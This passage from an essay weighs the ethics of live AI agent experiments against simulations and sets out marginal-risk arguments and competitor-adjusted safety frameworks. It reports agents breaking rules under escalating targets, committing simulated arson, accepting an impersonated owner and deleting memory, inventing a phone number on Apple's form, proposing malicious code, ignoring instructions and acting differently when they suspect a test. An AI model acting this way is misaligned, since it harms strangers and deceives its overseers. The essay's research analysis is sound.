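Existing commercial risk helps to excuse an experiment only when, as with the full cart, adding more makes no difference. Publishing a persuasion technique that every propagandist already uses may add nothing. But each accident or unwanted message adds harm, whatever other agents have done. Parfit makes the same point with a torture machine that is already half primed. Pressing the button does the same harm whether other torturers or lightning primed it.

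Philosophers disagree about why small contributions can be wrong. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit sometimes appealed to the harm people do together. By 1988 he thought the effects of each act were enough to explain the wrong. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) discusses Frank Jackson's argument that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, need not look beyond the single act. Shrader-Frechette (1987) accepts that people should not ignore tiny effects on large numbers of people but finds Parfit's main arguments for his account of those effects "highly questionable". The dispute matters most when one contributor makes no difference. When harms add up, as wasted minutes do, a researcher can work out an experiment's harm from that experiment alone.

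That calculation should include any further experiments the study encourages. The Reddit moderators opposed publication partly because they expected it to invite more intrusions. If each published study led to half a further study on average, the first would cause two studies' worth of harm in total, including its own.

### Safety frameworks that adjust to competitors

Some AI companies have included a similar appeal to existing risk in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out which safeguards their most capable models need. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". As conditions for doing so, OpenAI said it would confirm that the risks had actually changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully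 increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework, which contains this clause. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices meet new laws in California and the EU. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

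The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a comparable clause in a footnote. It allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall risk and make the case to the US government for regulation. OpenAI's clause is stricter about the safeguards that remain, while Anthropic's put more emphasis on getting the government to reduce the overall risk.

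An invented example shows why OpenAI's condition about overall risk matters. Suppose a company's filters stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop only 80%. If the company weakens its filters so that they stop 90%, they are still more protective than the rival's, but they let through ten times as many dangerous requests as before.

| | Both receive 100 dangerous requests | The rival receives 10,000 and the company 100 |
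|---|---|---|
| Requests let through before the change | 21 | 2,001 |
| Requests let through after the change | 30 | 2,010 |
| Increase in the total | 43% | 0.4% |

In both cases the company lets through nine more dangerous requests. The increase looks serious when the companies are the same size and negligible when the rival is much larger. If "meaningfully" refers to the percentage, the condition lets a small company lower its standards further than a large one.

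The baseline can also rise, because each relaxation adds to the existing risk against which the next company measures its own. Suppose a regulator allows any change that adds no more than 1% to current risk and recalculates the baseline each time. If every change adds the full 1%, the risk doubles after 70 changes and is more than seven times the original level after 200. Measuring each 1% against the original baseline would slow the growth, so that 200 changes would triple the risk, but only a limit on total risk would stop it.

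Field experiments and products could each lead the other to take more risk. Researchers can defend an unsupervised agent by pointing to similar products, and a company can defend its next product by pointing to an experiment that ended without disaster. Andon Labs has already moved from experiments to products, going from running its own shops to offering Pion to other businesses. This need not be harmful if the experiments show which controls work. It becomes dangerous when researchers and companies each treat what the other did as proof that it is acceptable.

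### What stopping the small contributor would achieve

Defenders of experiments can reply that stopping the experiments alone would protect hardly anyone. In the first invented example, a complete ban on the research would reduce total expected harm by only 0.2%. A regulator with limited staff might prevent far more harm by making one popular product safer.

This is a good argument about where regulators should spend their time, but the ban would still protect anyone the experiments would have harmed. Stopping the experiment would make no difference to anyone only in a full-cart case. The argument also gives regulators a reason to restrict commercial deployment, the larger source of risk, and they could do that while restricting the experiments too.

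A ban on field experiments may also leave the agent operating, because researchers who could no longer run a shop as an experiment might run it as a business. The public would then face the same risk and probably lose the published results. This argument is strong against rules that cover only work labeled "research", but weaker against rules that cover anyone who lets an agent contact strangers without approval.

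A better defense of field experiments is that the people most exposed to commercial agents stand to gain most from learning how those agents fail. The National Academies' *Ethical Conduct of Clinical Research Involving Children* (2004) warns that a "no risk" standard would rule out much research that can improve children's health. Requiring field experiments to add no risk would similarly rule out much useful research on agents.

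The Zurich study produced knowledge that is useful to platforms trying to find covert bots and could benefit Reddit's users. The researchers reported that no member had raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* notes that Reddit had removed 21 of the 34 accounts, which left 13 undetected.

But the benefit was smaller than it might have been. The researchers discarded 583 of the 1,061 posts they had commented on, so more than half yielded no data for the main results. They also withheld the full paper. The public still learned something from a copy of the summary and from Jaidka and Ahmed's analysis, but the released comments are not labeled by model or condition. Researchers who justify an experiment by its benefits to the people exposed should count only the benefits likely to reach those people.

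### Consent and responsibility

An experiment can wrong people without harming them. Someone who secretly reads a stranger's diary may do no harm, but the stranger can still object. The forum members objected partly for this kind of reason, because they had come to argue with people and the researchers secretly used them to test an AI. A company that did the same to sell something would face the same objection, so the objection doesn't depend on a general dislike of experiments.

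Being exposed to a risk is also different from agreeing to it. A customer who lets a commercial agent shop for them accepts some chance of a mistake in return for convenience, but a stranger whom the agent emails hasn't agreed to any risk. Strangers who already receive messages from other agents have not thereby given permission for more.

In medical challenge studies, researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine or drug. Sen and colleagues use these studies as a model for what they call social challenge studies, such as the Zurich experiment. Volunteers in the medical studies learn the risks and agree to them, and researchers take steps to keep the infection from spreading to others. In a field experiment with an open-ended agent, however, the people at risk may all be outside the study, and the researchers may not know beforehand who they will be.

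Researchers then often cannot get individual consent, but they have partial substitutes. They can get permission from someone with authority over the space, such as a forum's moderators or a software project's maintainers. They could also ask a community whether it would accept a certain kind of deception in general, without announcing when it would happen. The Retraction Watch reader who moderates other sites suggested this, drawing on the philosopher Sissela Bok's work on secrecy. Neither substitute works for unsolicited email, because nobody has authority over strangers' inboxes as a group. To justify such emails, researchers need very low risk, honest disclosure and a real benefit, and even then some recipients may reasonably object.

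Responsibility is separate from harm and consent. Sen and colleagues describe how researchers at the University of Minnesota secretly sent flawed code to the maintainers of Linux, a widely used operating system, to study how well they reviewed it. In 2026 an agent in AISI's test proposed malicious code to another public project. Maintainers have to check the bad code in either case, but the Minnesota researchers chose to deceive them, while AISI's staff had meant their agent to attack a simulation.

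Parfit holds that blame depends on what people intended and had reason to believe, not on how their acts turned out. On this view, AISI's staff are not to blame for choosing to deceive anyone, but they may be to blame for not anticipating what a more capable agent would do. If they repeated the test unchanged, the expected harm might be the same, but they would deserve more blame because they now know what can happen.

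Parfit also denies that blame is a fixed quantity that wrongdoers divide among themselves. Two people who murder someone together do not each deserve half the blame a single murderer would. A company whose agents send millions of unwanted emails does far more harm than a research group whose agent sends 300, but the company's fault does not reduce the group's. If the group's agent damages a stranger's work, the group still owes that person an explanation and help repairing it.

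## Whether safer methods would yield the same knowledge

The benefit of a field experiment is what researchers learn from it beyond what the next safer method would have shown. Safer methods include simulating the outside world, letting volunteers deal with an agent on a private server, and analysing records of commercial use. If a simulation would have revealed the same flaw, the experiment put the strangers who dealt with the live agent at risk unnecessarily.

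### Simulated businesses and towns

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) introduces Econ-SafeBench, a set of 828 simulated business decisions. An agent might manage a portfolio, set wages or choose prices for an online platform, and in each case a rule limits what it may do. In some versions, the user asks the agent to break the rule. In others, a character such as a manager pushes the agent to break it, or nobody asks and the agent has a target to meet.

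All eight models broke rules, in 8.5% to 40.6% of their actions. Six of them did so more often when the user asked them to than when they were only given a target. The pattern reversed in one portfolio task, where every model refused an explicit request to exceed a limit on risky holdings, but two exceeded it more than 90% of the time when given only a target return. Researchers who test only how agents respond to requests to break rules would miss these violations.

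In a longer version, agents worked for 30 rounds and remembered earlier ones, and their target rose every ten rounds. A matched group kept the original target throughout. In the portfolio task, all eight models obeyed the limit for the first ten rounds. Once the target exceeded what any permitted trade could achieve, an average of 87.5% of actions in the next ten rounds broke the limit. The matched group never broke it. In a wage-setting task, the final target of 2,200 yuan was below the legal minimum of 2,320, and five of the eight models paid the illegal wage.

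AI Village's kindness emails had no such comparison group, so nobody could tell whether the wording of the goal caused the flood of email. Econ-SafeBench provides good evidence that an escalating target can cause misconduct, but it doesn't show that this happened with the emails. Ling and colleagues also acknowledge that pressure in real businesses may build more gradually than in their test.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a much looser simulation, built by the company Emergence AI. For 15 days, ten agents live in a virtual town where they need energy to survive and can vote on laws. They have tools for punching, intimidation and arson, though the rules forbid violence and arson. The company ran five towns that differed only in the models behind the agents. The results in the table come from this paper.

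| Model behind the agents | Recorded crimes | What happened to the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten survived |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All died within 7 days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | All died in about 4 days |
| A mixture of models | 352 | Seven died |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crimes were still rising at the end |

Emergence AI ran each set-up several times and reports similar overall patterns, but its figures for each town come from a single run. The most interesting result is that Claude agents committed no crimes in a town of their own but did commit some in the mixed town. The company suggests that they picked up this behaviour from the other agents there. They may also have been retaliating, or competing for scarce energy. The company says it is not making causal claims about the models.

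Gemini's agents committed 111 arsons in a simulated town, according to The Deep View's *Study raises new red flags on the safety of agents* (2026). A model may treat arson there as part of a game, so this is weak evidence about what it would do with real property.

A simulation also protects outsiders only if its agents can't reach beyond it. Emergence World gives its agents live news, weather and some internet access, and Emergence AI reports that agents tried to interact with other environments in ways it had not anticipated. AISI's agents reached real people while working on a simulated network. Akkil and colleagues note that researchers can switch off Emergence World's live data, which also makes a run easier to repeat.

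### Volunteers and commercial records

A private server lets real people interact with an agent that cannot reach most of the public. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents fail. The agents ran OpenClaw on isolated virtual machines and had email accounts and a private chat server. The researchers reported eleven case studies, most of them failures, and five further attempts that the agents largely resisted.

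In one case, a researcher changed her display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent noticed the trick in the channel where they had been talking, because the account behind the name had not changed. When she opened a new private channel, the agent accepted the false identity and deleted its own memory files at her request. Another agent refused to give out a Social Security number from an email, but then forwarded the whole email, including the number.

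A programmer could now turn both tricks into an automated test, but somebody had to think of them first. Several researchers had tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. This is a strong reason to involve people, though they can be informed volunteers.

The server was not completely closed. One agent published an account of its week on Moltbook, the social platform for agents, and named six researchers without their consent. Another person's agent then put that agent on a public list of "arrests" for stealing a password. In a later case, the agent emailed its contacts a false accusation that a researcher had made up. Because the agents used real email accounts and posted publicly, the test among volunteers became a small field experiment.

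The study was designed to show that failures exist, not to measure how often they happen. The researchers did not record every unsuccessful attempt, so nobody can calculate a failure rate. People also started most of the agents' actions, which makes the study a poor guide to what agents do when left alone. It could be hard to tell whether agents were acting on their own. One owner shut down an agent that seemed to be stuck in an endless conversation with another, then learned that a person had been prompting them every few messages.

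Researchers can analyse commercial records, as Anthropic did with its customers' tool calls, to learn how common a practice is without exposing anyone to a new agent. But the records can't show how an agent would handle a job no customer has given it, and they may not include recipients' reactions to an agent's messages.

### How an agent published an iPhone app

In the first CRUX experiment, Kapoor and colleagues tested whether an agent could handle the paperwork of publishing software, which most coding tests leave out. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. Setting this up took about eight hours of human work and $50 in model fees. They did two practice runs without submitting anything, to avoid adding test apps to Apple's review queue.

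In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to build a simple app for breathing exercises, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and almost all the rest went to repeated checks on whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being told to save money, the agent began handing the checks to helper agents and keeping shorter notes, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

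People stepped in five times. The researchers attributed only one of these to the agent, which could not find login details they had already given it. The others resulted from Apple's rules and security measures or from a crash in OpenClaw. For example, Apple blocks simulated clicks on certain security prompts, so a person had to deal with them.

The agent's other mistake was to enter a fake phone number on Apple's form, using one reserved for fiction instead of asking the researchers for a real one. They had told the agent that they were evaluating it and would count any unnecessary help. Kapoor and colleagues think this may explain why it did not ask, though they can't be sure.

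Apple approved the app despite the false number. It also overlooked a sound switch that did nothing and a screenshot with obvious formatting errors. The reviewers raised no objections, so the experiment did not show how the agent would have argued with them.

Kapoor and colleagues told Apple's product security team about the results four weeks before publishing them, because spammers could use the same method. For someone who didn't keep checking the queue, each app would cost $25 in model fees, so $1,000 would pay for 40 submissions. The researchers report no reply from Apple or change in its policy, though Apple may have acted without telling them.

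The run itself probably did very little harm. It took up some of a reviewer's time and added one slightly broken app to a very large app store.

### Which findings needed a live setting

The table sorts the main findings by whether a closed test could have produced them, and gives the response that the researchers describe.

| Finding | Method | Could a closed test show it? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
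| Rising targets make agents break rules | Simulation | Yes | A call for stronger safety training and testing |
| Claude agents commit crimes in mixed company | Simulation | Yes | A call for formally verified safeguards |
| An agent accepts an impostor as its owner | Private server | Yes, once someone thinks of the trick | A proposed partial fix |
| An agent invents a phone number | Live run | Probably, with a copy of the form | Plans for live monitoring in later runs |
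| Apple approves a faulty app with a false number | Live run | No | A warning to Apple |
| Developers object to an agent's thank-you emails | Live run | Partly, by asking developers | A rule that AI Village's agents need approval to contact people |

Apple's approval is the clearest case of a finding that needed a live setting. A reviewer in a mock App Store would have applied whatever standards the researchers expected Apple to apply. If Apple had agreed, the researchers could have obtained the same finding more safely, with a few senior staff aware of the test while ordinary reviewers treated the app like any other.

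The emails are a less clear case. A closed test with a copy of Gmail could have shown that the agents would send thank-you notes in bulk, and a survey could have shown whether programmers wanted them. Still, AI Village's team had not predicted how negatively some people would react, and a survey might have understated their anger.

Few of the responses involve a change by anyone who sells agents. AI Village's approval rule is an improvement, but by itself it prevents only harm that AI Village would have caused. The same is true of the monitoring that Kapoor and colleagues planned, and of the stricter tests that AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI introduced after the incidents of summer 2026. These changes make research safer, but they help justify its risks only if companies also use what the researchers learned to make their products safer.

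### The case for live settings

Simulations leave out obstacles that their designers did not think of, such as Apple's block on simulated clicks. *OpenApps* similarly criticizes tests that use fixed copies of existing apps, because agents in everyday use meet many variations in design and content. It presents simulated apps that vary in these ways. This makes closed tests more realistic, but designers still have to decide what to vary.

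A live run can also save researchers work. Kapoor and colleagues point out that, as agents improve, building a convincing simulation can take more effort than using the real environment. This is a good practical argument, but it covers only the researchers' effort. A live run can be easier for them because members of the public act as the customers, reviewers and recipients without pay.

Another argument is that models may behave differently when they notice that a test is artificial. In every harmful run of Anthropic's simulated hacking task, the models treated at least part of the situation as fake, which supports this concern. A simulation can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is if the model would have held back in a situation it thought was real. It can also make a model look safer than it is if the model behaves well because it suspects that someone is watching.

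A live setting solves this problem only if the model believes it is in ordinary use. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent about the evaluation because they think hiding one from a capable model is increasingly futile. They argue that this doesn't matter when measuring ability, since an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can. Their argument holds for the app, but the phone number concerns how the agent chose to behave, and the researchers' instructions may have influenced that choice.

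### What a single live run leaves unknown

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in open-world evaluations. One success shows that something is possible but not how often it happens. An agent that can publish an app only 20% of the time may still succeed in the one run that researchers observe. A live environment also changes over time, so a later run may not be comparable.

Human help adds to the uncertainty. Researchers can reasonably help an agent past a security prompt to learn how much it can do under good conditions. But to estimate the risk from unsupervised agents, they need to know how far it would have got alone.

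The CRUX experiment also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the warning about unnecessary help caused the agent to invent a number. A closed test could show this. For the $1,000 the live run cost, the researchers could have paid for about 40 mock submissions at $25 each, given half of the agents the warning, and compared how often each group invented a number. Building a copy of Apple's forms would have taken extra work, but no outsider would have had to deal with the agents.

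The CRUX team later used a method that avoids some of these problems. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes "shadow evaluations", in which an agent tackles the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result. The task is real and the graders are experts on it. The team reports in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the agents ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be. The researchers got this useful evidence that agents disregard instructions without sending anything to strangers.

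### What a live run is worth

To compare a live run with a closed test, we can estimate how much harm each would avert. Suppose, for illustration, that a live run has a 5% chance of revealing a failure, that fixing the failure would avert 100 units of harm, and that companies adopt the fix half the time. The run would then avert 0.05 × 100 × 0.5 = 2.5 units of harm on average.

If a closed test would have revealed the failure in 60% of those cases, only the other 40% count in favour of the live run, so it adds 2.5 × 0.4 = 1 unit. D is therefore 1 in the formula for marginal risk, and the experiment's own expected harm must not exceed that. A run with an expected harm of 2 units would be better than doing nothing, but a mistake if the closed test were available.

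The answer depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | What the live run adds |
|---|---|
| No change | 1 unit |
| A closed test would reveal 90% of the failures | 0.25 units |
| Companies adopt only 10% of fixes | 0.2 units |
| Companies adopt half of the fixes after a live finding, but a quarter after a closed test | 1.75 units |

The last row gives the best argument for a live run when a closed test would find the same flaw. A company may dismiss a simulated failure as unrealistic, but a faulty app that its own reviewers approved is harder to dismiss. If live findings persuade more companies, a live run has some value even when it reveals nothing new. Researchers who rely on this argument should have evidence that companies respond differently to live findings.

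Human approval can improve the balance between harm and knowledge because researchers still learn from blocked actions. Suppose the live run has an expected harm of 2 units. If a reviewer stops nine in ten harmful messages, the expected harm falls to 0.2 units. The researchers still learn what the agent tried to send, though not how the recipients would have reacted. Even if this reduces the additional harm the run prevents from 1 unit to 0.6, the run now prevents more harm than it causes.

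The studies compared here provide few of the numbers that such a calculation needs.

| Quantity | Value in the example | What the studies provide |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a live run reveals a failure | 5% | A rough guide from AI Village, whose operators stepped in over the treatment of outsiders during four of 16 goals |
| Harm that the fix would avert | 100 units | No estimate |
| Chance that companies adopt the fix | 50% | A few individual responses, but no rate |
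| Share of failures that a closed test would also reveal | 60% | No matched live and closed tests |
| Expected harm of the live run | At most 1 unit | Descriptions of harm, but no estimate of its expected value |

AI Village's figure does not measure the 5%, because some of the problems were already known and a new run may reveal nothing worth fixing. Econ-SafeBench measures failure rates precisely, but only within its simulation. CRUX reports its financial cost to within a few dollars but does not estimate the burden on Apple.

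The share of failures that a closed test would reveal is probably the easiest of these quantities to measure. Before each live run, researchers could test the same agent on a closed version of the task and publish a list of the failures they found. They could then count the failures that appeared only in the live run. A dozen such projects would give a rough estimate of the share. The closed tests would also let researchers fix some problems before strangers interacted with the agent.
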